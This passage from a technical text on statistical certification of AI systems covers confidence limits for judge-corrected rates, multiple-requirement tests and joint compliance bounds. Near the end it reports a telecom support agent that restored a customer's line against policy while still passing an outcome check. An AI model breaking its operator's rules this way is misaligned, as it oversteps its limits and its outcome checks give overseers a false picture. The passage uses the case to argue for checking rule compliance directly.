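The sup-t band can be much narrower than Bonferroni's when a specification contains many similar requirements. In the earlier example, a tester scores the same answers under 100 almost identical definitions of harm. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.99, Bonferroni's band extends 3.48 standard errors on either side of each estimate, while the sup-t band extends only about 2.2. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller report smaller gains in two economic applications, where the sup-t band was 35% and 15% narrower than Bonferroni's.

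### An interval for judge-corrected rates

Lee and colleagues apply the delta method to the formula in R1, with adjustments for small samples. They add one success and one failure to the counts behind q0 and q1, and about two of each to the counts behind p. Writing these adjusted values with a tilde, the interval is

θ̃ + d ± z · √[p̃(1 − p̃)/ñ + (1 − θ̃)² · q̃0(1 − q̃0)/m̃0 + θ̃² · q̃1(1 − q̃1)/m̃1] / (q̃0 + q̃1 − 1).

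Here ñ, m̃0 and m̃1 are the sample sizes after the additions, z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, and d is a small correction to the centre. The method cuts off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1. For the running example, it gives 0.940 to 1.

This interval had close to 95% coverage in the simulations described earlier. Lee and colleagues also tested it on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous answers from two models. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, and the researchers split the data 100 times into 90% test and 10% labelled cases. For each of six models, the interval contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, and its average width was between 0.18 and 0.27. Coverage may have been high partly because the test part contained 90% of the pairs that defined the true win rate, so its estimates varied less than those from a fresh sample would.

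The certifier can also narrow the interval by choosing which cases to have labelled. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for judges with low error rates:

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) · √((1 − q0)/(1 − q1)).

In the running example, the rule assigns about 355 of the 400 labelled cases to compliant answers and 45 to violations. If the estimates stayed the same, the standard error of θ would fall from 0.0201 to 0.0159, and the lower limit from the unadjusted delta method would rise from 0.936 to 0.944.

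Using only human labels may be better than using the judge. Suppose human reviewers labelled 400 randomly chosen answers from the assistant and found 10 violations, the same 2.5% rate. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the compliance rate would have a lower limit of 0.954, which is higher than any of the judge-based limits above, and it needs no large-sample approximation.

Lee and colleagues work out when using a judge gives a lower-variance estimate than using the same number of labels for direct human review. A judge helps most when the true rate is near 50%. At a compliance rate of 0.975, a judge that is equally accurate on compliant and noncompliant answers would have to label about 97.7% of each correctly to beat direct review, even if it scored an unlimited number of test answers. None of the seven judges in the Chatbot Arena comparison was accurate enough for its task. A judge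 is more useful when one labelled set is reused for many evaluations, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

### Small samples

The delta method assumes that each estimate is approximately normal and that the formula is nearly linear over the likely range of errors. Small samples can violate both assumptions. For example, if the assistant treats both prompts in every matched pair the same way, the interval for the refusal gap shrinks to a single point, as the normal-approximation interval did for a test with no harmful answers.

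Curvature also makes the corrected estimate biased. For a judge whose two accuracy rates both equal q, Lee and colleagues find that the correction reduces bias only if the number of labelled cases exceeds roughly 2q/(2q − 1)². This threshold is about 3 cases for q = 0.9, 30 for q = 0.6 and 2,550 for q = 0.51. Even above it, the interval may be too wide to be useful.

### Denominators near zero

More data can't fix the problem when J = 0, because the judge's verdicts then carry no information about θ. A procedure with 95% coverage must include each possible θ at least 95% of the time, so its intervals must average at least 0.95 in length on a scale from 0 to 1. When J is close to 0, the data look almost the same as when J = 0, so the intervals must still be nearly that long.

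The statisticians Leon Gleser and Jiunn Hwang proved a general version of this result in 1987. For an unrestricted ratio whose denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero, any procedure that always returns a finite interval has worst-case coverage of zero. The delta method returns a finite interval whenever the estimated denominator isn't exactly zero, so it can't be valid for all such ratios.

Fieller's method avoids the problem by not dividing. For any candidate value c, the quantity

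p + q0 − 1 − c · (q0 + q1 − 1)

is exactly 0 when c is the true θ, even if the denominator is 0. It is a weighted sum of base quantities, so its standard error is easy to calculate and needs no straight-line approximation. The method keeps every c for which the estimate of this quantity is within 1.96 standard errors of 0. If the estimated denominator is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, the resulting set extends to infinity before anyone restricts it to the range from 0 to 1.

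For R1 the denominator is far from zero, and Fieller's lower limit of 0.937 is almost the same as the delta method's 0.936. The two methods differ more for the weak judge from earlier, which recognises 60% of compliant answers and 60% of violations. Its 95% interval is 0.59 to 1.41 with the delta method and 0.69 to 1.76 with Fieller's. Fieller's interval extends further above the estimate than below it because decreasing the denominator raises the ratio more than increasing it by the same amount lowers it. With only 40 labelled cases of each kind instead of 150, Fieller's set would be unbounded, while the delta method would still give a finite interval.

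### Kinks and the bootstrap

Absolute values, minimums and maximums have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly. For example, |u − v| has a kink at u = v, and the maximum of two rates has one where the rates are equal. The delta method needs a derivative, which does not exist at a kink.

Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead. The software draws a new sample from the observed data with replacement, recalculates the formula, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results estimates the sampling error. This procedure doesn't calculate a derivative, but it still depends on differentiability. Fang and Santos (2014), in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, proved that when the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, the ordinary bootstrap works if and only if the formula is differentiable at the true values. Their first two examples of formulas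 for which it can fail are the absolute value of a mean and the maximum of two means. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds the same failure when researchers estimate the value of the better of two treatments and the two are equally good.

The error can be large. Suppose a specification requires the higher of two compliance rates to be at least 0.90, and both true rates are just below 0.90. The certifier issues a certificate if more than 95% of the bootstrap maxima are above 0.90. For each rate, consider the share of its own bootstrap results that fall below 0.90. In large independent samples, each share is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Both rates have to fall below 0.90 for the maximum to do so, so the certificate is issued when the product of the two shares is below 0.05. The probability of this is

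0.05 · (1 + ln 20) = 0.20,

four times the intended 5%. With ten equal rates, it is above 99%. The highest estimate is usually too high by luck, and choosing the highest again in every bootstrap sample adds to the error.

The same bias makes the bootstrap too cautious for an upper bound on a maximum. If two harm rates are both just above the permitted 0.02, the bootstrap wrongly certifies the higher one as within the limit only about 0.1% of the time. The main danger is therefore false certification that at least one rate is high enough, or that two groups differ.

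Fang and Santos propose a bootstrap that treats the kink separately. It uses resampling only to estimate the errors in the base quantities, then applies an estimate of how the formula responds to errors in each direction. For a maximum, this requires a rule for which rates are close enough to count as tied, and the errors in all the tied rates are carried through the maximum.

Removing the kink is often simpler. For R2, the certifier can compute an interval for u − v, which has no kink, and then take the largest absolute value in that interval. The limit of 0.029 above came from this calculation, so it remains correct even if the two refusal rates are equal. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, use Hoeffding's inequality for a model's accuracy but build a separate method based on subsamples for gaps of this kind, which measure fairness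 between groups.

### One score for the whole expression

One can also bound a formula directly, without a large-sample approximation. In *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues do this for software that monitors decisions about people, such as loan approvals. They combine individual observations into a new score whose average equals the whole expression, then apply Hoeffding's inequality to that score.

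For u − v, the new score is the refusal score of one answer in the first language minus that of one answer in the second. For a product of two rates, it is the product of two independent scores. If a product uses the same data source twice, the two scores come from different observations, because multiplying a score by itself would give the wrong average.

Henzinger and colleagues report that this was always at least as accurate as adding separate intervals, and much more accurate for long sums. With Hoeffding's inequality, however, the gain comes only from not dividing the error allowance, because the score for a sum of ten rates can still range from 0 to 10, as interval arithmetic would assume. At δ = 0.05, for two rates, the combined interval is about 8% narrower than the one from a box, and for ten rates it is 21% narrower. In the running example, it gives an upper limit of 0.076 on the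 refusal gap, so R2 fails.

Division also causes difficulty because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. Henzinger and colleagues rewrite expressions with division as A + B/C, compute an interval for each of the three parts at δ/3, and combine them with interval arithmetic. For R1, this brings back the problem of q0 appearing in both B and C.

Both weaknesses have a remedy. The certifier can check θ ≥ c without dividing, as Fieller's method does, and can replace Hoeffding's inequality with the interval of Ming and colleagues, which adapts to the variance and is valid at any sample size. For R1, the certifier divides the 2,000 test answers into 200 groups of ten, and matches each group with one labelled compliant answer and one labelled violation. The score for each group is

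a + (1 − c) · b0 − c · b1 − (1 − c).

Here, a is the share of the ten answers that the judge approves, b0 is 1 if the judge recognises the violation, and b1 is 1 if it recognises the compliant answer. The expected value of this score is (q0 + q1 − 1) · (θ − c). If the expected value is positive and the judge is better than chance, then θ is above c. The certifier has to fix the groups before seeing the scores.

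With δ = 0.05, the largest c for which the interval excludes 0 is about 0.93. The same interval applied to randomly paired refusal scores gives an upper limit of about 0.034 for R2. If each requirement gets a third of the allowance, so that all the limits hold simultaneously, the figures are about 0.92 and 0.037. The Clopper–Pearson box, with the same joint guarantee, gives 0.910 and 0.041. Bounding the formula directly can therefore give a certifier tighter limits that remain valid in small samples, though the gain is smaller than the delta method suggests.

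### Optimal uncertainty quantification

The methods so far each start from a particular inequality or approximation. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018) starts from the assumptions instead. It calculates the lowest and highest probability of failure across every scenario consistent with what is known about a system, so no valid bound based on the same information can be tighter.

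For example, suppose every answer has a harm score between 0 and 1, and the average score is 0.01. Scores of 0.5 or more are most common in the scenario where every such answer scores exactly 0.5 and every other answer scores 0. Then 0.01/0.5 = 2% of answers score 0.5 or more, so 2% is the upper bound. This is Markov's inequality, and the bound can't be improved without more information because this scenario reaches it. Owhadi and colleagues prove that many harder problems also reduce to scenarios with only a few possible values, which a computer can search.

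Their main example is a steel ball fired at a steel plate, where failure means that the ball doesn't pierce the plate. McDiarmid's inequality, a standard concentration inequality, gives an upper bound of 66.4% on the probability of failure, using the average size of the hole and how much each of three inputs can change it. The best possible bound from the same information is 43.7%, so about a third of the 66.4% is due to the looseness of the inequality. If the exact formula for the size of the hole is known, the bound falls to 37.9%.

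The calculation can also show which uncertainties matter. Knowing more precisely how much the angle of impact affects the hole would not change the 43.7% bound. But the 37.9% bound comes from a numerical search, and it would be too low if the search missed the worst scenario. Owhadi and colleagues label it a numerical result, not a theorem.

The method gives one of three verdicts. If the highest possible failure probability is within the limit, the system is safe. If the lowest is above the limit, it is unsafe. Otherwise the information is insufficient, and the same calculations can identify which experiment would be most useful.

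These calculations are hard to apply to AI evaluations mainly because they treat the information as certain, while a certifier has only a random sample. Owhadi and colleagues leave that case to later work because it isn't obvious what an optimal bound would mean there. Phan and Learned-Miller's limit for a single average is one answer, for limits that never fall when the sample average rises. For longer formulas, the certifier can first compute a confidence limit and then find the worst scenario consistent with it. For example, if the data show with 95% confidence that the average harm score is at most 0.015, then with the same confidence at most 3% of answers score 0.5 or more.

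## Requirements joined by "and" and "or"

A confidence box gives limits for every base quantity at once, whatever the data. A certificate for "R1 and R2 and R3" guarantees less, because the certifier issues it only when all three requirements pass. The certifier can therefore test each requirement at the full δ, but must still split δ when requirements are joined by "or" or when choosing among several models.

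### Testing every requirement at the full δ

Suppose the certifier has a separate test for each requirement, and each test passes a violating system with probability at most δ. The certifier issues the certificate only if every test passes. Now take any system that violates the specification. It violates at least one requirement, say requirement j. A false certificate needs test j to pass, so

P(false certificate) ≤ P(test j passes) ≤ δ.

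This procedure is the intersection-union test. The proof works for any number of requirements and doesn't assume that the tests are independent. The proof does require j to be a fixed fact about the system, which it is.

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, gave this proof for buyers who inspect manufactured goods. Its example is upholstery fabric, which must meet nine standards for properties such as strength, shrinkage, colorfastness and flammability. Some measurements are averages, others are counts, and some are probably correlated. A realistic joint model would therefore be very hard to build, but the buyer needs only nine ordinary tests.

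Berger also showed that, under mild conditions, the limit of δ is exact. The worst case is a product that just fails one standard and easily meets the rest. It then passes the other eight tests almost every time, so whether it is rejected depends almost entirely on the ninth.

An older theorem by the statistician Erich Lehmann implies that the procedure is hard to improve. Under certain conditions, it gives good products at least as good a chance of acceptance as any other rule that has the same δ and never withdraws acceptance when a measurement improves. *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities* (Liu and Berger, 1993) presents more powerful tests for normally distributed estimates. But where Lehmann's conditions hold, any such test must sometimes refuse a certificate because the results got better, which would be difficult to explain to a developer.

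### One certificate or 100 published bounds

Suppose a specification has 100 requirements, each limiting a different violation rate to 1%. The certifier runs n tests for each requirement and passes it only if there are no violations. A system whose rate is above 1% for some requirement passes that requirement with probability below 0.99ⁿ. For the all-pass certificate, this probability must be at most 0.05, so n = 299 is enough.

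Suppose the certifier instead publishes a list of the requirements that passed, and states with 95% confidence that everything on the list is true. If all 100 rates are slightly above 1%, each requirement has about a 5% chance of getting onto the list by luck. With 299 tests each and independent samples, the list contains about five false entries on average, and 99.4% of test campaigns produce at least one. Limiting each requirement's error probability to 0.05/100 = 0.0005 solves the problem, but increases the number of tests per requirement from 299 to 757, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.0005.

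| Claim | δ per requirement | Tests per requirement | Total tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate issued only if all 100 pass | 0.05 | 299 | 29,900 |
| List of whichever requirements pass | 0.0005 | 757 | 75,700 |

When all 100 requirements pass, the certificate and the list contain the same statements. Their guarantees differ because the two certifiers would have acted differently with other data. If one requirement had failed, the certifier who issues only all-pass certificates would have published nothing, while the other would have published a shorter list that could also be wrong.

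The all-pass rule often rejects good systems. Suppose every true violation rate is 0.01%, a hundredth of the limit. The assistant passes a single 299-prompt test 97% of the time, but it passes all 100 tests only about 5% of the time. With 757 prompts per requirement, its chance of passing all 100 is about 1 in 2,000.

The remedy is a larger test that tolerates a few violations. With 1,049 prompts per requirement and up to five violations allowed, the chance of passing a system at the 1% limit is still below 5%. An assistant with true rates of 0.1% now passes all 100 tests about 93% of the time. The certifier needs fewer prompts to make the tests valid, but has to give up much of that reduction so that good systems have a fair chance of passing.

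### Co-primary endpoints in medical trials

Drug regulators have long dealt with the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) uses the term "co-primary endpoints" for outcomes that must all improve before a drug counts as effective. For example, a migraine drug may have to relieve both pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom. Each endpoint is tested with the full error allowance.

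The guidance also warns that requiring success on every endpoint reduces power, which lowers the chance of approving an effective drug. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent endpoints, it has only a 64% chance of success on both. Each endpoint needs about a 90% chance for the joint chance to reach 80%. FDA advises against more than two co-primary endpoints unless the additional ones are clinically very important.

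Each test could perhaps be more lenient to make up for this. Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022), in *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, point out that a drug with no effect on either of two independent endpoints passes both tests at the 0.025 level with probability 0.025² = 0.000625. Raising each level to √0.025 ≈ 0.158 would increase that probability to 0.025. They acknowledge that the right adjustment depends on how the tests are related.

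The risk of wrongly approving a drug also depends on how the drug can fail. A drug that works very well for one endpoint and not at all for the other passes the more lenient rule almost 16% of the time. This is Berger's worst case, and FDA rejects the adjustment because each endpoint is critical. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that is excellent at everything except avoiding harmful output.

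### "Or" and "at least m of n"

A certificate for "A or B" is false only if the system violates both requirements. In that case, passing either test produces a false certificate, so the certifier has to split δ between the two tests. The FDA calculates that a drug with no effect on ten independent endpoints, each tested at 2.5%, would appear to work on at least one of them about 22% of the time.

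When a specification mixes "and" and "or", the certifier can work up from the individual requirements. The error level of an "and" is the largest of its parts' levels, and the error level of an "or" is their sum. For example, testing R1 at 0.05 and R2 and R3 at 0.025 each gives "R1 and (R2 or R3)" an overall level of 0.05. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) applies this reasoning to experiments on product changes. The analyst corrects the tests for an improvement in at least one metric, but not the tests that check that no other metric has become unacceptably worse.

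Some specifications require at least m of n requirements to hold. The certifier can test each requirement at level δ/(n − m + 1) and issue the certificate if at least m pass. A system that violates the specification violates at least n − m + 1 requirements. If at least m tests pass, at most n − m fail, so any fixed set of n − m + 1 violated requirements must include at least one that wrongly passed. By the union bound over that set, the probability that the certifier wrongly issues the certificate is at most δ.

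The rule gives each requirement δ when all n must hold and δ/n when one is enough. For "at least 95 of 100", each requirement gets 0.05/6 and needs 477 tests without a violation. The assistant with true violation rates of 0.01% is certified about 68% of the time, compared with 5% when all 100 had to pass.

Closed testing can also show which requirements hold. The certifier tests every combination of possible violations at level δ, and rules out a combination only if the tests reject it and every larger combination that contains it. An exercise in *Multiple testing* (2026) has four hypotheses and an error level of 0.01. If each hypothesis stands for a violation of one requirement, the data rule out every combination except a violation of the first requirement, the second, or both. The certifier can then say with 99% confidence that the third and fourth requirements hold.

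### Refuting an "or"

To refute "A or B", an auditor must show that both are false, so the intersection-union test applies again. *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (Cieślak and Czyżewski, 2026) studies a vendor who claims that some permitted setting lets a classifier answer at least 90% of inputs with at most 10% errors. The auditor can reject the claim if every setting fails its own test, and does not need to correct for the number of settings.

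More settings still make the audit more expensive. Let each setting accept inputs whose confidence scores fall in up to K intervals, let κ be the minimum share of inputs it has to answer, and let γ be the margin by which every setting misses the error limit. For large K and small γ, the number of samples needed grows like

K(1 − κ)/(κγ²),

apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling K therefore roughly doubles the audit. The reason is that some setting usually looks better than it is, because it happens to decline the inputs where the sample contains many errors. A high κ leaves less room for this. In simulations with K = 4, this cost was 4.4 times smaller at κ = 0.9 than at κ = 0.5.

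### Choosing a setting with Learn then Test

A developer who tries several models or settings and keeps the best one also relies on an "or", so testing each separately at the full δ isn't enough.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, provide a general solution:

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each setting, compute a p-value, which is the smallest δ at which it would pass its test.
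3. Certify a set of settings by a rule that keeps the probability of certifying any violating setting at or below δ.

The developer can then use any setting in the certified set, even the one that looks most helpful on the same data, because the guarantee covers the whole set.

The simplest rule for step 3 is to divide δ equally among the settings, but fixed sequence testing often does better. The developer orders the settings in advance, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a violating setting only if the first violating setting in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

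Suppose a safety filter has 100 possible thresholds and the harm rate must be at most 1%. If the developer splits δ equally among the thresholds, certifying one takes 757 answers with no harmful ones. Testing the thresholds in order from strictest to most permissive reduces this to 299, and the same prompts can be reused for every threshold. However, if the strictest threshold fails by bad luck, the developer can't certify any of the others. Starting from several points in the order reduces this risk, but the developer then has to divide δ among them.

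Graphical testing is more flexible. Each setting begins with a share of δ, and when a setting passes, its share moves to other settings according to weights the developer chose beforehand. With two settings at 0.025 each, a pass for one lets the developer test the other at 0.05. If only one setting violates the limit, its test never uses more than 0.05. If both do, the first false pass must happen at 0.025, so the total chance of any false pass is still at most 0.05.

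These rules can use nearly all of the error allowance. In an image-recognition experiment with δ = 0.1, Angelopoulos and colleagues limited both the rate of false alarms about unfamiliar images and the rate of missing the correct label. The graphical method exceeded these limits in 10% of random data splits, the maximum that δ allows.

### Several risks at once

If a setting has to satisfy several limits, Learn then Test uses the largest of the setting's p-values. This is an intersection-union test within each setting, so the only correction needed is for the number of settings. With 100 settings and three limits, splitting δ equally gives each setting's test δ/100 instead of δ/300.

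In *MultiRisk*, Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that even this correction is too conservative when the limits have a natural order of priority. Their system compares an answer's scores with a series of thresholds, and the first score above its threshold determines the response, such as refusing or adding a warning about uncertainty. The algorithm sets the first threshold so that it uses up its risk budget, then sets the second given the first, and so on, which avoids testing every combination. In an experiment with two safety limits and one uncertainty limit on language-model answers, the algorithm kept each risk close to its target.

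The guarantee is weaker than that of Learn then Test because it limits each risk only on average over calibration samples. A 2% limit would allow half of all calibration samples to produce systems with a 1% harm rate and the other half to produce systems with 3%. A developer who calibrates many systems may accept this, but it doesn't supply a δ for a certificate about one assistant. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) extends this kind of guarantee to several risks and recovers some of the risk budget that earlier methods left unused.

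When a system has many adjustable parts, the number of bounds can grow quickly. *CP-Agent* (2026), which describes a language-model agent for programming contests, splits δ across all candidate controllers, thresholds and steps so that every bound holds at once. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) lists every share of δ that its proof uses, so readers can check that the total, at most 3δ/4, stays within δ.

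### C-SafeGen's certified configurations

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies Learn then Test to text generation. A guardrail model checks each claim as the language model writes it, and the system regenerates any claim flagged as too risky. A configuration specifies, among other things, how strict this check is.

C-SafeGen can compute an upper limit on the risk of one configuration, or certify a set of configurations that all stay below a chosen risk. For a set, configuration j passes if its p-value is at most δⱼ, where the δⱼ add up to δ. The proof multiplies probabilities as if the tests were independent, which they aren't if the configurations share calibration prompts. The result still holds by the union bound, which doesn't require independence.

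Kang and colleagues tested the method with a risk limit of 0.10 on two sets of harmful prompts and two sizes of Llama model. Every configuration had an observed risk below 0.10, and stricter checks gave lower and more stable risks.

The limit applies to average risk, although the printed theorems read as if it applied to the risk of an individual answer. An average of 0.10 could mean that one answer in ten is certainly unsafe. Risk here means the guardrail's estimate of how likely an answer is to be unsafe. The method uses the same guardrail to steer the generation and to score the result, so any harm the guardrail fails to recognise is neither filtered out nor counted in the certificate. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certification depends on the guardrail's quality and could become unreliable if new kinds of prompts appear after deployment.

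### Logical rules in statistical model checking

Statistical model checking runs a system with random behavior many times to test whether it satisfies a logical formula. *Statistical probabilistic model checking with a focus on time-bounded properties* (Younes and Simmons, 2006) presents this approach as an alternative to numerical methods, which scale poorly to large systems. The test can err by accepting a false formula or by rejecting a true one.

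| Formula | Chance of false acceptance is at most | Chance of false rejection is at most |
|---|---|---|
| not A | A's limit for false rejection | A's limit for false acceptance |
| A and B | the larger of the two limits | the sum of the two limits |
| A or B | the sum of the two limits | the larger of the two limits |

The larger limit for accepting "A and B" again comes from the intersection-union test. The "or" row follows from the "not" and "and" rows, because "A or B" means "not (not A and not B)".

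*Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) gives the same rules for negation and for falsely accepting an "and". But for falsely rejecting an "and", it gives the smallest of the separate limits, which is too low. Suppose A and B are both true, and their tests wrongly reject them 5% and 1% of the time. The paper's rule gives a limit of 1%, but the checker rejects "A and B" whenever either test rejects its part, which happens between 5% and 6% of the time. A tool that reports violations as well as compliance therefore has to split its allowance for false rejections between the parts.

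Nested probability statements, such as "for at least 95% of prompts, the assistant answers safely at least 99% of the time", are harder to check. One answer can't show whether a prompt meets the inner condition, so the tester has to run a separate test for each prompt, and these tests can be wrong. *Statistical Verification of Hyperproperties for Cyber-Physical System* (2019) likewise evaluates the inner statement first, then treats the result as a label.

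If the inner test passes bad prompts with probability up to b, an assistant with only 95% good prompts can have a pass rate of up to 0.95 + 0.05b. The outer test has to use this figure as its threshold, which is 0.9525 when b = 0.05. If the inner test also fails good prompts 5% of the time, even an assistant that meets the inner condition on every prompt would have a pass rate of only 0.95, and the outer test could not certify it with any amount of data.

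More reliable inner tests solve this, but they require many answers. To reduce b to 0.01, the tester needs 459 safe answers in a row for each prompt. The outer test then needs 60 prompts that all pass, for a total of 27,540 answers. Legay and Delahaye note that the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of nested tests.

In this example, Markov's inequality allows a test that needs fewer answers. If the tester asks 5,990 prompts once each and finds no unsafe answers, the overall violation rate is at most 0.05% with 95% confidence. At most 5% of prompts can then have a violation rate above 1%. A single unsafe answer fails the test in both designs, so the assistant must be almost flawless to pass.

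### R1, R2 and R3 at the full δ

In the running example, the certifier can now test each requirement at δ = 0.05. Some splitting remains inside R1 and R2, because their formulas contain several base quantities:

- R1 needs a lower limit for p, an upper limit for q1 and a lower limit for q0, each with a failure probability of 0.05/3.
- R2 is itself an "and", of u − v ≤ 0.05 and v − u ≤ 0.05. Each inequality gets the full 0.05, which it divides between one limit for u and one for v.
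- R3 needs only an upper limit for h, with a failure probability of 0.05.

The table shows the results with Clopper–Pearson limits and exact ranges.

| Requirement | Limit from the six-way box | Limit at the full δ |
|---|---|---|
| R1: θ at least 0.90 | 0.910 | 0.92 |
| R2: refusal gap at most 0.05 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| R3: harm rate at most 0.02 | 0.017 | 0.0145 |

All three pass, as they did with the box, but by wider margins. R3 would pass with up to 29 harmful answers in 2,000 instead of 23, so an assistant with a true harm rate of 1% passes R3 about 98% of the time, compared with 79% under the six-way split.

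The certifier can also use a different method for each requirement. The direct bounds from the previous section, about 0.93 for R1 and 0.034 for R2, are valid for an all-pass certificate, provided the certifier chose the methods before seeing the data. They could not serve as joint limits because each used the full 0.05.

The certificate can state that R1, R2 and R3 all hold, with δ = 0.05, but it cannot claim 95% joint confidence that θ is at least 0.92, the refusal gap is at most 0.035 and the harm rate is at most 0.0145. To publish limits on all three quantities with that joint confidence, the certifier would have to go back to splitting the error allowance among them.

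## From separate pass rates to the chance that everything holds at once

A certificate for "R1 and R2 and R3" limits three separate rates. Someone who relies on a single answer may instead want a guarantee that this answer probably meets every requirement. The separate rates don't determine the joint rate, which is the share of answers that meet all the requirements, because it also depends on whether the violations fall on the same answers or on different ones. For example, if each of 100 requirements has a violation rate of exactly 1% and the violations all fall on different answers, every answer violates one requirement.

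Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, gave ten language models writing tasks with up to ten instructions, such as avoiding a word or using bullet points, and checked each instruction with a program. In one comparison, answers met all five instructions on 57.4% of prompts and all ten on 21.3%. With ten instructions, the average pass rate for a single instruction could still have been as high as 92%, because an answer fails if it misses even one. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, the rates for meeting all five and all ten were 81.5% and 65.7%. If an answer meets nine instructions, a judge that overlooks the one violation will pass it, so a judge's mistakes can considerably inflate the measured rate of meeting all ten.

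A joint rate makes sense only for requirements that a single answer can meet or violate. Each answer is either compliant or not, and either harmful or not, so R1 and R3 qualify. R2 compares refusal rates in two languages, so a single answer can't meet or violate it.

### Fréchet bounds

Let p₁, …, p_m be the shares of answers that meet each of m requirements. An answer that meets all of them also meets the one with the lowest pass rate, so the joint rate can't exceed the smallest p. For the lower limit, apply the union bound to violations: the share of answers with at least one violation is at most the sum of the separate violation rates. Together,

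max(0, 1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − p_m)]) ≤ P(all met) ≤ min(p₁, …, p_m).

These are the Fréchet bounds. Every value between them is possible, so nobody can tighten them using the separate rates alone.

Suppose an assistant meets each of 100 requirements 99% of the time, and that a set of 100 answers contains one violation of each requirement. If all 100 violations occur in the same answer, the other 99 answers meet every requirement and the joint rate is 0.99. If every violation occurs in a different answer, the joint rate is 0. If the violations are independent, the joint rate is the product of the separate rates, 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

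The range is much narrower when violations are rare. With pass rates of 99.9%, the bounds are 0.90 and 0.999, and independence gives 0.905. Assuming independence would raise the lower bound by only half a percentage point, so a certifier has little reason to assume it. But the lower bound is uninformative whenever the violation rates add up to 1 or more.

Some specifications have joint pass rates at the Fréchet floor. For example, needless refusals and harmful outputs are both violations, but one answer can hardly be both. If 5% of answers are needless refusals and another 1% are harmful, then 94% are neither, which equals the floor.

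Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, checks 456 recorded runs of a telecom support agent against 20 rules from the company's policy and procedures. The agent broke a rule about message format in 452 runs, so at most 4 runs could have met all 20 rules. Huang sets this rule aside. For the other 19, the Fréchet bounds on the share of runs with no violations are 0 and 0.71, and the product of the pass rates is 0.268. The actual share was 118 of 456, or 0.259. Assuming independence therefore gave nearly the right answer, but no one could have known that from the separate rates. It may have worked partly because some rules apply only to certain faults, which spreads violations over different runs and offsets any tendency for them to cluster.

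### One sum over answers and another over test campaigns

A certifier has confidence limits instead of exact rates. Suppose the violation rate for requirement j is at most ε_j with confidence 1 − δ_j. Huang's rule for combining such limits is that the share of runs with at least one violation is at most

ε₁ + … + ε_m, with confidence at least 1 − (δ₁ + … + δ_m).

Each sum comes from a separate union bound. The first allows for different requirements failing on different runs, and the second allows for different limits being wrong in different test campaigns. With unlimited data, the δ's could approach zero, but we would still need the first sum because even exact separate pass rates don't determine the joint rate.

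In the running example, the six-way box puts the compliance rate at 0.910 or higher and the harmful-output rate at 0.017 or lower, with 95% joint confidence. If both rates refer to the same distribution of prompts, at least 0.910 − 0.017 = 89.3% of answers are both compliant and harmless. Testing each requirement at the full δ gives tighter limits of 0.92 and 0.0145, which raise this bound to 90.5% but lower the confidence to 90%.

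The certifier can avoid the second sum by fixing the thresholds beforehand and publishing only if every requirement passes. By the intersection-union argument, an all-pass certificate then gives 95% confidence that compliance is at least 0.90 and harm is at most 0.02, and therefore that at least 88% of answers meet both requirements. The certifier still needs the first sum, because the all-pass rule does not affect how violations are spread over answers.

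Huang applies the same reasoning to benchmarks that check only whether an agent reached the right outcome. Let F be the event that a run fails the outcome check, V the event that it violates a rule, and B the event that it violates a rule but passes the check. Every violating run either fails the check or belongs to B, so

P(V) ≤ P(F) + P(B).

If tests limit P(F) to u and P(B) to b, then P(V) is at most u + b. The probabilities that the two limits are wrong also add up, as before. A limit on P(F) alone does not limit P(V), because an agent could pass every outcome check while breaking a rule in every run.

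The missing term was large in the telecom data. The outcome check passed 225 runs, and the agent broke at least one of the 19 rules in 160 of them. In one such run, the agent read that a line's contract had ended, restored the line anyway and then transferred the customer to a human. The outcome check required only the transfer, so the run passed. Running more outcome checks would not reveal such violations, so a tester has to check whether the agent followed the rules.

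### The price of adding separate limits

Suppose a certifier wants to show, with 95% confidence, that at most 1% of answers violate any of 100 requirements. If the certifier adds separate limits, each requirement gets a hundredth of the permitted 1% and a hundredth of the error allowance. Each violation rate must then be at most 0.01%, with a failure probability of 0.0005. This takes n tests without a violation, where

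0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.0005,

so n is about 76,000. If each requirement has its own prompts, the total is 7.6 million answers. Using the all-pass rule to avoid the second sum reduces the number per requirement to about 30,000.

If the certifier instead scores all 100 requirements on the same answers, an answer is clean only if it meets every one, and the joint violation rate becomes a single base quantity. The 299 clean tests that were enough for one requirement in the previous section are then enough for all 100 together. The certifier doesn't need to assume anything about how the violations are related, because each answer shows which ones occurred together.

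The telecom runs show the same contrast on a smaller scale. The agent never broke seven of the rules. The 456 runs consist of four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and attempts at the same task may resemble one another, so Huang counts tasks as the independent units. For one of these rules, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 2.6%.

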